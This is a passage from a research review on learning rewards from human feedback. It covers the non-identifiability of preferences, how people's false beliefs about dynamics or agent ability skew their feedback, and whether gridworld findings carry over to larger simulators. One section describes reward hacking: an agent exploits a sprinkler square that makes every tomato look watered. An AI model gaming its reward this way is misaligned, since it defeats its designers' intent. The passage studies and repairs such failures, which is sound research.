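Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem arises for any observed behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which includes everything that turns the reward into behaviour, such as biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Watching the person on more maps doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can account for behaviour on those maps too.

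An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person gets a reward for exactly the moves they make, and greedily collects it.
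- The person gets a penalty for exactly the moves they make, and always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to generate the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation probably has to be longer, since it must specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

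They do prove that simplicity can't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly, because it takes about as much code as the original explanation. Shah and colleagues had to exclude this reversed explanation by assumption. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be a single character long.

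Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

An experimenter using a gridworld can make the problem much smaller. Gong and Zhang (2020) argue in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that the impossibility result depends on leaving the person's reasoning process open, so it no longer applies if the learner fixes that process and leaves only the reward and the believed dynamics unknown. They accept that some ambiguity remains. Ann and Ben, for instance, reason in exactly the same way and still can't be told apart on the map with the deep hole.

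### An experiment with icy and grassy maps

The ambiguity matters in practice only if people's beliefs about the dynamics change their feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 211 people, reported in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. They changed what participants believed about the ground and kept the goal the same.

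Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a walk to a cookie. The 20 maps each had 6 × 12 squares and 12 to 25 holes, with the start and the goal at opposite ends of the same row. Shaheen and colleagues solved each map in a stable and a slippery version, with a reward of −1 per step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. Elfie never slipped in the stable version. In the slippery version, whenever she was on a square next to a hole, she slipped towards it a third of the time. At that rate, the risk of falling far outweighs a few extra steps, as calculated earlier. Shaheen and colleagues chose maps on which the best routes for the two versions started with the same three steps and then separated widely.

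The experiment had these steps:

1. Participants saw pictures of both dry grass and ice. The software then randomly assigned each person to maps in one of the two styles.
2. They looked at two plans, one along the holes and one well away from them, and rated how likely Elfie was to slip on each, from 1 to 5. They also drew some routes of their own. These answers served as a baseline.
3. They read one of two texts, again assigned at random. One said that the ground was stable and the cliff edges were completely safe. The other said that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both said that squares away from the cliffs were always safe.
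4. They rated the risk again.
5. They played three feedback games in random order, with five scored rounds of each.

In the comparison game, participants chose between two routes generated by noisy versions of the best policies for stable and slippery ground. In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it. In the third game, a variant of the off switch, they placed up to five obstacles on the route, and Elfie kept her plan up to each obstacle and replanned from there.

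Shaheen and colleagues never showed participants Elfie carrying out a plan, because people who watched her slip or stay upright would have changed their beliefs during the experiment.

They scored each person's feedback by how close the chosen routes were to the best routes for each kind of ground:

score = [distance from stable routes + (125 − distance from slippery routes)] / 2

The distance measure compares the shapes of two paths even if one has more steps. The distance between a straight path and one that hugs the edge of the map is 125. If the two best routes on a map are 100 apart, following the cautious one scores 112.5 and following the short one scores 12.5. Shaheen and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that one unit was one standard deviation.

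### How much of the effect went through beliefs

Comparing the groups who read different texts shows whether the text changed the feedback, but not why. *Mediation analysis* divides the effect into a part that passes through a measured intermediate step, here the rated risk of slipping, and a part that doesn't. It first estimates how much the text changed the rating (a). It then estimates how much the feedback changes with the rating (b) by comparing people who read the same text but gave different ratings. The *indirect effect* is a × b, and the *direct effect* is the difference in feedback between the groups that remains after accounting for the ratings.

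| | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe text on rated risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Effect of rated risk on cautious feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Remaining direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The negative numbers mean that people who read the safe text expected fewer slips and favoured shorter routes. The indirect and direct effects add up to a shift of about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. Rated risk accounts for a little over half of the shift on grassy maps and about a third on icy ones.

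Shaheen and colleagues detected no difference between comparisons, corrections and obstacles, either in the direct effect of the text or in the link between rated risk and feedback. They conclude that switching to another kind of feedback wouldn't remove the problem. That is a sensible reading, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the three kinds are equally affected.

The same caution applies to their claim that the effect doesn't depend on the pictures. The estimated difference between the indirect effects is −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102. The data are therefore consistent with both equal effects and a much larger effect on grassy maps.

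### What the experiment leaves open

The total effect of the text is the most secure result, because each person read a randomly assigned text. The division into direct and indirect effects is less certain, because people's beliefs were not randomly assigned. A naturally cautious person might both rate the edge as riskier and choose wider routes than someone else who read the same text. The baseline answers correct for some of this, but probably not all.

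Some participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, but a text that begins "BE CAREFUL!" and calls cliff edges dangerous comes close to an instruction. Compliance could explain part of the direct effect. It could also inflate the indirect effect, since someone who has just read that the edge is dangerous may rate it as high-risk without believing it. A single rating from 1 to 5 is also a crude measure of belief, so some of belief's effect was probably counted as part of the direct effect.

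Almost all participants (97%) were affiliated with Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. People other than students probably take account of slippery ground too, but the size of the shift could differ in other groups, such as people who work with robots.

The manipulation was also drastic. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that real misconceptions may be subtler than the difference between perfectly safe and extremely slippery. By the earlier slip calculation, mistakenly believing in a slip risk of just 2% can change which route seems best when a fall is bad enough. The experiment didn't test whether people adjust their feedback to such small risks, or whether planning on dangerous ground is harder, which could also change their answers.

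Perhaps the most serious objection is that in real use, people would often see the agent act and could correct their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues reply that observation won't always correct them, because a cautious person may never let the agent near the edge and so never see that it is safe. They also cite research on risk in which people kept their beliefs despite contrary evidence. Their reply is plausible, but they leave testing it to future work.

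The experiment also doesn't show how much worse a learned reward would be. Shaheen and colleagues didn't fit a reward function to the feedback, and a shift of one standard deviation in the shape of a route can't be converted into lost return. To measure this, an experimenter could take the feedback from people who read the danger text, infer a reward with a learner that assumes stable ground, and score the resulting policy on stable ground. Shaheen and colleagues have published their data and code, so someone could try this without recruiting new participants.

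### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

A learner with a model of what a person believes about the dynamics could use it to interpret their feedback. One way to infer those beliefs is to watch the person do tasks with a stated reward. If the stated reward puts no penalty on edge squares and Ben still avoids them, his beliefs about the dynamics are the likely reason.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a two-stage method. The learner first uses demonstrations on tasks with known rewards to find the believed dynamics that best explain the person's actions, assuming the person is noisily rational. It then keeps these dynamics fixed while it infers the reward in a new task.

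The test used a 7 × 7 grid and simulated people who had the controls mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move the agent down. A standard method that assumed these people knew the controls failed to learn the reward. The same method recovered accurate rewards when a first stage learned what these people believed each control did. A version that estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

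The known tasks have to be varied, because with only one task, any behaviour is consistent with the person believing that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues could use each of the 49 squares as a target, and the estimated beliefs became more accurate as they added tasks. They simulated 1,000 demonstrations per task, far more than a real person would give.

In another study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method estimated that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Software then used this estimate to work out where each player was trying to go, and steered there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully much more often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75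 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is good evidence that real people can act on wrong beliefs about the dynamics, but weaker evidence that the method identified those beliefs correctly. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues didn't infer anyone's reward in this study, so the evidence that their method improves reward inference comes only from simulated people.

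The method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises several earlier methods, including this one, for assuming that a person's policy is fixed. Someone who is still learning how the agent moves will give feedback that reflects different beliefs at different times.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Tasks with known rewards aren't always available, so Gong and Zhang infer the reward and the believed dynamics together, from people's ratings of a robot's behaviour. Their learner assumes that the person imagines how the robot ought to act, given their own wishes and beliefs, and gives high ratings to behaviour that matches:

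expected rating = top rating × (π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the imagined policy takes action a in state s, and n is the number of moves. If the top rating is 5 and the robot makes two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is 5 × √0.36 = 3. The learner then searches for the rewards and beliefs that best explain all the ratings.

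In simulations on a 7 × 7 grid, one corner was good and another was bad, and the simulated person wrongly believed that the up and down controls were swapped. A version of the method that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of the true reward. The full method learned the right pattern of rewards and also identified the person's mistake. The distance between the learned and true rewards was 12.2 with the full method and 26.7 with the other version.

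These simulations favoured the method because they generated ratings from the same kind of model that the learner assumed. Gong and Zhang also measured the distance between reward functions instead of lost return, although a complete reversal would be harmful by any measure. Joint estimation worked in their study but did poorly in Reddy and colleagues' test. The two studies differed in both feedback and algorithm, so they don't show which of these explains the different results.

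Gong and Zhang also tried the method on real people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella would keep it dry but might make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others saw one on wheels, with 12 valid responses for each. Before seeing the robot act, people thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while using an umbrella (3.58 against 2.92 on a scale from 1 to 5), although the experimenters had made it less likely to. People also cared more about the humanoid getting wet.

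The full method correctly inferred from the ratings that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared less about keeping it dry. This shows on real feedback that ignoring false beliefs can reverse a conclusion about what people want. But the sample was small, and the test checked only whether the method got the direction of two differences right.

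### Which preference models mix goals with beliefs

A learner may not need to know a person's beliefs if it can separate the influence of those beliefs from the influence of the reward. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) analyse when a learner can do this using comparisons of trajectory segments.

In the main example, a robot has to reach a treasure towards the right of a grid. One person wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right. This person prefers a segment in which the robot moves to the left edge. A learner that assumes people judge by regret and know the true dynamics can explain this preference only by assigning a large reward to the left. The robot then goes left and stays there.

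Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, which is its partial return plus the person's own estimate of how well things will go from its last square:

bootstrapped return = Σ r(s, a) + V(last square)

V can be completely wrong. The learner estimates V and r separately, which is possible because r counts for every move in a segment, while V counts only for the square where the segment ends. In the example, the false belief gives the left edge a high V, but the learner still assigns the reward to the treasure.

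The table summarises their results for a learner that knows the true dynamics and has unlimited comparisons. "Yes" means the learner recovers a reward function that matches what the person wants.

| How people judge segments | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
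| Regret, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, but it fails when people judge by regret and have false beliefs. The delivery experiment by Knox and colleagues suggests that this could matter, because people gave the starting square a weight about halfway between 0, the weight under bootstrapped return, and −1, the weight under regret. Marklund and Van Roy mention that a term for the starting square could be added to their model.

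The analysis also assumes tasks that never end. If episodes stop at the goal and all segments have the same length, the problem with the constant remains.

Separating V from r takes a lot of data. On a 5 × 5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy simulated one person with true beliefs about the grid and another who thought it wrapped around. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 36 usable answers per person, as in the delivery experiment, collecting 15,000 choices would take more than 400 participants.

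Learning was faster when both segments ended on the same square, because V then cancels out. This suggests a simple test for Ann and Ben. The experimenter shows them two finished walks with the same start and end, one along the edge and one around it, and points out that the agent didn't slip on either. If Ben judges only what happened, he prefers the shorter walk along the edge, while Ann still prefers the detour. The test fails if Ben instead judges the decision and rates the edge walk lower because the agent could have slipped, so the experimenter should pilot the wording of the question first.

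### Beliefs about the agent's abilities

People may also have beliefs about how well the agent will act. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive to its destination along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road far from it. The cliff road is better if the car will drive perfectly on that stretch and afterwards. If training will leave the car with some faults, the longer road is better. A person who expects perfect driving and prefers the cliff road could therefore teach the car to take a route it can't drive safely.

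Their model of preferences is similar to the regret model, but it measures each action against the policy the person expects the agent to follow rather than the best possible policy. In a simple version of the cliff example, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a point where the agent can choose to win or lose. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent will choose to win more than half the time. The regret model assumes that the agent will always choose to win.

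Dandekar and colleagues also argue that people giving feedback should have accurate beliefs about what the agent will be able to do after training. They prove a limit on how much return the agent loses as people's beliefs move away from this ideal. In their simulations, feedback based on beliefs close to the ideal usually produced the best policies, and feedback that assumed a perfect agent often did worse. The ideal may require knowledge that nobody has, and they don't propose calculating it in practice.

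They also ran an experiment with people, whose preferences changed significantly when information changed their beliefs about the agent's abilities. Together with Shaheen and colleagues' results, this shows that feedback can depend on beliefs about both the ground and the agent.

Feedback alone may not reveal which of the two a person has in mind. Ben would choose the same detour if he thought the ground was firm but the agent was clumsy enough to fall 5% of the time. If the agent really is that clumsy, the detour is the right choice. An experimenter who tells people that the ground is firm should also tell them how reliably the agent moves. That reliability may change during training, so early feedback about a clumsy agent could make a later, more skilful one too cautious.

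People can also be wrong about what they have just seen. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a simulated robot hand that sometimes only hovered in front of a ball. People watching on video thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. A learner given the viewers' beliefs could attribute the reward to grasping instead of hovering. This kind of mistake should be rare on a small grid with the whole map in view.

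### Asking about beliefs directly

A simpler remedy is to ask people what they think will happen. *RENEW* (2026) separates this question from what they want. In its example, a predicted path takes an agent through a wall. Someone asked which path is better may choose this one because it reaches the goal sooner, but someone asked which path is plausible will reject it. *RENEW* uses the answers about plausibility to correct an AI system's model of its environment. An experimenter could use the same kind of question to find out what a participant believes.

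Experimenters can also tell participants the true dynamics. This may work, because in Shaheen and colleagues' study a few lines of text changed the average risk rating by about one standard deviation, even when the pictures suggested the opposite. People with long experience of a real machine might be harder to persuade.

Combining these steps makes sense for a grid experiment. The experimenter explains how often the agent slips, asks participants to estimate the chance of a fall on a few marked routes, and includes some maps with shallow holes. The experimenter can then infer the reward twice, once with the true dynamics and once with each participant's estimates. If the two rewards lead to different routes, the conclusion about what people want depends on what they believed, and the experimenter should report both rewards.

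## Which grid results hold in larger tasks

Most of the results so far come from maps with at most a few hundred squares. The most direct way to test whether they hold in larger tasks is to run the same method on a grid and on something larger. Four studies did this. In three, the main finding was the same in both settings, although some details changed. In the fourth, the ranking of methods changed from task to task and from grid to grid.

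### Designing rewards for a grid and a robot arm

A designer who writes a reward function by hand usually looks for one that works on every training map, and a change that fixes one map often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each map instead. A learner then combined these into one, treating each as noisy evidence about the true reward:

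P(designer writes w for map M) ∝ exp(β · true return of the best route on M under w)

The learner multiplies these probabilities across the maps and plans with the resulting average reward. If a map has no lava, every weight on lava produces the same route, so the learner draws no conclusion about lava from it.

In the grid study, 30 people worked with five maps that together had five kinds of terrain. Participants saw the best route under a hidden reward and moved sliders until the agent's route matched it. In the second study, 60 people did the same for a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Four sliders set the importance of the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Everyone tried both ways of designing a reward.

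The table gives the F statistic for each difference, which measures the size of the difference relative to unexplained variation. F grows with the number of participants, so the value in brackets is F converted into the share of variation that the design method explains, excluding differences between people.

| Advantage of separate rewards | Grid, 30 people | Robot arm, 60 people |
|---|---|---|
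| Less time | 4.6 (13%) | 11.0 (16%) |
| Less lost return in new settings | 10.3 (26%) | 38.7 (40%) |
| Rated easier to use | 33.6 (53%) | 40.8 (41%) |

All six differences are statistically significant. Averaged over the two tasks, separate rewards took 51.4% less time and lost 69.8% less return. The sizes of the differences on the grid and the arm are not strictly comparable, because participants on the grid always wrote the separate rewards first, when they had the least practice, while the experimenters varied the order for the arm.

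The result probably carried over because the designer's job was the same in both tasks. Participants had to balance four or five known features across several scenes, and a planner controlled the joints. They never had to work out which features mattered, so the studies provide little evidence about tasks where that is the hard part.

Ratner and colleagues then tested the limits of the method on the grid, which is easier to manipulate. Separate rewards helped when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, or all five, the two approaches did about equally well. The saving in time was significant with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine. Nobody has checked whether the same limits apply to the arm.

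### Errors in the model of the person

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a wrong model of the person reduces the accuracy of the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour, which is 0 if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the two differ more.

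Their grids were three 8 × 4 maps with lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint with a smaller reward. Moves did not go as intended 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or were short-sighted, while the learner assumed they were noisily rational and had correct beliefs. The learner had to estimate only the reward at the goal, choosing from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4.

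In Lunar Lander, the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad, with 32 candidates. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of the thrusters, and others had not finished training. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people, who often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. They trained a network to imitate these people and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal pilot to get a series of increasingly accurate models of them.

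The pattern was the same on the grids and in Lunar Lander, with simulated and with real people. The error in the reward shrank as the model of the person improved, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the reward. Hong and colleagues also prove a bound that fits this pattern:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · error in the model

The number c describes how sharply the person's behaviour depends on the reward. If the error in the model is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 when c is 1, but 20 when c is 0.001, which guarantees almost nothing. c may be similarly small for the very short-sighted people that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, since almost every candidate reward fitted their behaviour.

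Hong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that the data single out one reward, and both of their tasks had only one unknown number. Inferring the reward was no harder in Lunar Lander than in a grid, although Lunar Lander is harder to control. The bound also requires the probability of an action to change smoothly with the reward and have a single peak. This can fail even on a small grid, as in their 3 × 3 example, where moving up from the centre is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

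### Repairing a reward on a grid and in three simulators

Designers often write a reward that is nearly right but that an agent can exploit. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from such a reward and learn a correction from comparisons. In each round, they compare episodes from the current policy with episodes from a safe but mediocre one. Two rules restrict the correction:

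- If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, leave the rewards in both episodes alone.
- If it ranks a pair wrongly, lower the rewards in the worse episode and leave the better one alone.

The small task was a grid where an agent should water tomatoes. One square has a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered, so an agent maximizing the written reward stands there. The larger tasks were simulators for merging traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin doses. Noisily rational simulated people made all the comparisons.

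| | Tomato grid | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing the state | 36 | 50 | 312 | 96 |
| Actions | 4 moves | 10 continuous controls | 3 choices | 1 continuous dose |
| Steps per episode | 100 | 300 | 192 | 5,760 |
| Comparisons per round | 361 | 361 | 6,241 | 1,521 |
| Return after two rounds | Beat all rivals | Tied with learning from scratch | Beat all rivals | Beat all rivals |
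| Effect of dropping one rule | No harm | No harm | Worse, mainly without the first | Worse, mainly without the second |

The main ranking from the grid held in the larger tasks. Repairing the reward never did worse than learning a new one from scratch, and it did better in every task except traffic. But the findings about the method's details did not hold. Dropping both rules hurt performance in all four tasks, whereas dropping just one did no harm on the grid. A researcher who simplified the method using only the grid could have removed a rule that the method needs in the pandemic or insulin simulator.

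The grid was more useful for explaining failures. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch had been trained on many pairs in which visiting more tomatoes was better. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but the learned reward counted every visit, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could see this failure on the map. They suspect the same thing happens in the simulators, where behaviour is harder to interpret.

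### Four kinds of feedback on six tasks

*MAVRL* infers one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the agent. Its tests with simulated feedback cover three grids and three standard control tasks: Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander. The table gives the normalised return, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten runs.

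| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

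On every grid, all four kinds of feedback together beat any single kind, but in Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone beat the combination by 22 points. Comparisons were the best single kind on the grid with traps and the worst in Lunar Lander. Results also differed between the grids, with demonstrations doing well on two and badly on the third. Testing only the grid with traps would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other two grids as well as Lunar Lander.

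The combination also had more feedback to learn from. On the grids, it received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while each single-kind learner received only its own share. A second test gave every learner the same total, which was 64 pieces of feedback on the grids and 256 in Lunar Lander:

| Task, with equal totals | Best single kind | All four | Demonstrations and ratings |
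|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 61.9 | 99.1 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 52.9 | 88.2 |
| Grid with traps | 74.5 (comparisons) | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 112.4 | 101.4 |

The advantage of using all four kinds of feedback disappeared on the grids. On the grid with traps, the combination was clearly worse than comparisons alone, while the gap on the grid with sparse rewards was within the margin of error. The amount of feedback mattered as much as the map. On the grid with a cliff, changing the amount moved stops from the best single kind of feedback, with a score of 84.1, to the worst, with 16.9.

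One ranking held on all three grids and in Lunar Lander. Learning a single reward from all the feedback beat learning four rewards and averaging them. Both methods use the same information, so their ranking may depend less on what each kind of feedback reveals in a given task.

### How segment regret reached robot manipulation

Sometimes an idea carries over to larger tasks only after researchers replace the algorithm. On the delivery grid, the learner that assumed segment regret relied on policies that Knox and colleagues had computed in advance. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) judged such algorithms unsuitable for tasks much more complex than the grids used to test them. They kept the regret model of human preferences but stopped learning a reward.

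Their derivation has three steps:

1. The *advantage* of a move, A\*(s, a), is its regret with the sign reversed. In the usual setting, it is 0 for the best move and negative for the others.
2. Suppose the agent also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy π\* then has an exact relationship to the advantage, A\*(s, a) = α · log π\*(a | s), where α sets the size of the bonus.
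3. In the noisy-rationality formula, each segment's score therefore becomes a sum of log probabilities. Without discounting, this gives

P(A over B) = exp(α · Σ_A log π) / [exp(α · Σ_A log π) + exp(α · Σ_B log π)]

The learner adjusts the policy π until this formula predicts people's answers. For example, suppose α = 1 and each segment has two moves. If the current policy gives each move in A a probability of 0.6 and each move in B a probability of 0.1, the scores are 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.1² = 0.01. The formula predicts that people prefer A with probability 0.36/0.37, or about 97%. If people prefer B, the learner makes the moves in B more likely.

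This method uses no reward function or planning. It also removes the problem of the unknown constant, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons from people who judge noisily by regret. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data.

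On simulated robot manipulation tasks with camera images as input, the method performed as well as others that first learn a reward and then train a policy on it. It was 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it did better on five of six tasks.

These results show that a learner can use regret in tasks much larger than a gridworld. They don't show that people judge robot arms by regret; Hejna and colleagues cite the delivery experiment to support that claim. The method also produces a policy for only one environment, whereas an inferred reward lets the experimenter plan again when the map or the dynamics change.

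Regret may also help explain why learners that assume partial return often succeed in large tasks. In their work on influencing people's answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite an earlier result that when such a learner receives answers based on regret, the "reward" it learns is equivalent to the advantage. An agent that maximises the advantage still picks the right moves, even though the learner had the wrong model of people.

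### What a grid leaves out

On a grid, the software reads the type of each square without error. A learner that works from camera images has to discover which parts of the image matter. If the learner is meant to penalise walking on grass, but the grass in the training images is always in shade, it may penalise shade instead, and more feedback on the same images will not correct it. A method that needs only a few answers on a grid with four colours could need far more with camera images, and the ranking of methods could change depending on how well each handles irrelevant detail.

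When a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, rather than a few grid moves, a small error in the model of that person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a pilot can push a lever by any amount, the recordings include a push of 0.7, and the pilot especially favours pushes between 0.6999 and 0.7001. The range is so narrow that a model without this quirk still describes the pilot almost perfectly. But if every recorded push falls in such a range, the learner can infer a completely wrong reward. Hong and colleagues prove that such a pilot exists for any set of recordings with continuous actions, though they consider the case unlikely in practice because the quirks have to coincide with the recorded actions. The same construction does not work with four moves, since a quirk large enough to mislead the learner would normally show up as a large error in the model.

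*Approximate planning.* An exact planner finds the policy that scores highest under the learned reward, but training may not. On the tomato grid, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained neural networks instead of planning exactly. When they started training from the safe policy, the agent did not exploit the sprinkler, so they had to start from random networks to study the problem. In the insulin simulator, a repaired reward worked well at first, but performance fell when training continued for much longer. Approximate planning also affects the scores. In Lunar Lander, a score of 100 stands for a policy trained on the true reward, which was evidently not the best possible policy, so the demonstrations could score 115.7.

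*Unknown features.* Ratner and colleagues gave participants a slider for every feature that mattered. In practice, a person might care about a feature the learner lacks, for example by avoiding grass only where it has flowers. A learner with a single weight for grass would average over patches with and without flowers and be wrong about both. A better model of the person's errors would not fix this, and the ranking of methods might depend on which can discover new features.

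Behaviour in larger tasks can be too complex for people to judge. A person can take in a whole route on a small map at a glance, but it is much harder to compare two records of 5,760 insulin steps, or two lockdown policies that differ in hundreds of decisions. People might then judge by the ending or by one striking event, and no value of β describes such judgements. The amount of work also grows. At one minute per comparison, a single round in the pandemic simulator would take 104 hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated people partly because collecting so many expert judgements would cost too much, so their results don't show how well repair works with real people.

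### Does failure on a grid mean failure everywhere?

Researchers often defend small tests by arguing that a method that fails on a grid will fail anywhere, which is true of some logical failures. For example, if people judge equal-length segments by partial return, their answers cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step. The proof doesn't depend on the map being a grid or on its size, so it also applies to a robot. A single small grid can also refute a claim that a method works in every decision problem.

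But the larger task has to meet the same conditions. The constant harmed the partial-return learner on the delivery grid because episodes there end at different times. Many simulators have a fixed episode length, so the constant does no harm. The insulin simulator is an example even though the simulated patient can die. After a death, the episode continues in an empty state with no reward until the last step. A researcher who rejected partial return for this simulator because of its failure on the delivery grid would be relying on a problem that the simulator doesn't have. (Partial return could still be a poor description of how people judge.)

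The method from the robotics study *Residual Reward Models* did well on robot tasks but failed on the tomato grid. It corrects a written reward, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, but without a safe policy for comparison. On the grid, it only compared episodes in which the agent headed for the sprinkler. It learned to value the three tomatoes on the way, and the agent never explored the rest of the map. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the written rewards in the robot tasks already led to real progress, which gave the method better behaviour to learn from. Their version also used a different training algorithm, which might have contributed to the difference in results.

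The results from *MAVRL* support the same conclusion. A learner given only demonstrations scored 46.5 on the grid with traps and 115.7 in Lunar Lander, although it had one demonstration on the grid and 32 in Lunar Lander.

A failure on a grid is a reason to look for its cause. The experimenter can remove the suspected cause and rerun the test, for example by making all episodes equally long or by starting from a better written reward. If the method then works, the experimenter can check whether the larger task has the feature that was removed. If the method still fails, the case against it is stronger.

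Success on a grid is weaker evidence. It shows that the method can work and that the code probably has no serious errors. But the simplified versions of reward repair also succeeded on the tomato grid, and did worse in the pandemic and insulin simulators.

### Are grids too easy?

Critics of gridworld tests can also argue that grids hide the differences between methods. When a grid has only a few colours of square, a handful of answers may determine the reward, so good and bad methods both succeed. Participants can see the whole map and count the steps, so they make few mistakes. For example, the seven users in the study by Ghosal and colleagues answered comparisons almost perfectly. A simple model such as noisy rationality may then look adequate only because the test was easy.

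Some grids are too easy, but larger tasks can be too easy as well. When *MAVRL* gave every learner the same amount of feedback, every method scored at least 97 in Acrobot and CartPole, so these tasks barely distinguished the methods. On the grids, the scores ranged from 15 to 99. Simple models of people have also failed on grids. The dog trainers' praise created loops on a map of nine squares, and false beliefs about slipping changed people's feedback on maps of 72 squares.

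The best argument for grids is that an experimenter can make them harder in only the respect under study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomatoes to make the task more difficult, and Knox and colleagues designed the delivery map so that the best routes were hard to find. Ratner and colleagues varied the number of terrains in each map and found that separate rewards lost their advantage when maps had the fewest or the most terrains. Since the rest of the task stayed much the same, they could attribute the change to the number of terrains. This would be harder with the robot arm, because adding an object also changes how the arm can move.

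But the experimenter has to know in which respect the grid must resemble the larger task. Nothing on the tomato grid suggested that the pandemic simulator would need one rule and the insulin simulator the other. Some difficulties may also be impossible to imitate on a grid. An experimenter could make routes very long or hide part of the map until people struggled to judge the routes, but their mistakes might be quite different from those of a doctor comparing two insulin records.

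## Moving to a robotic simulator: reasons, costs and what to measure

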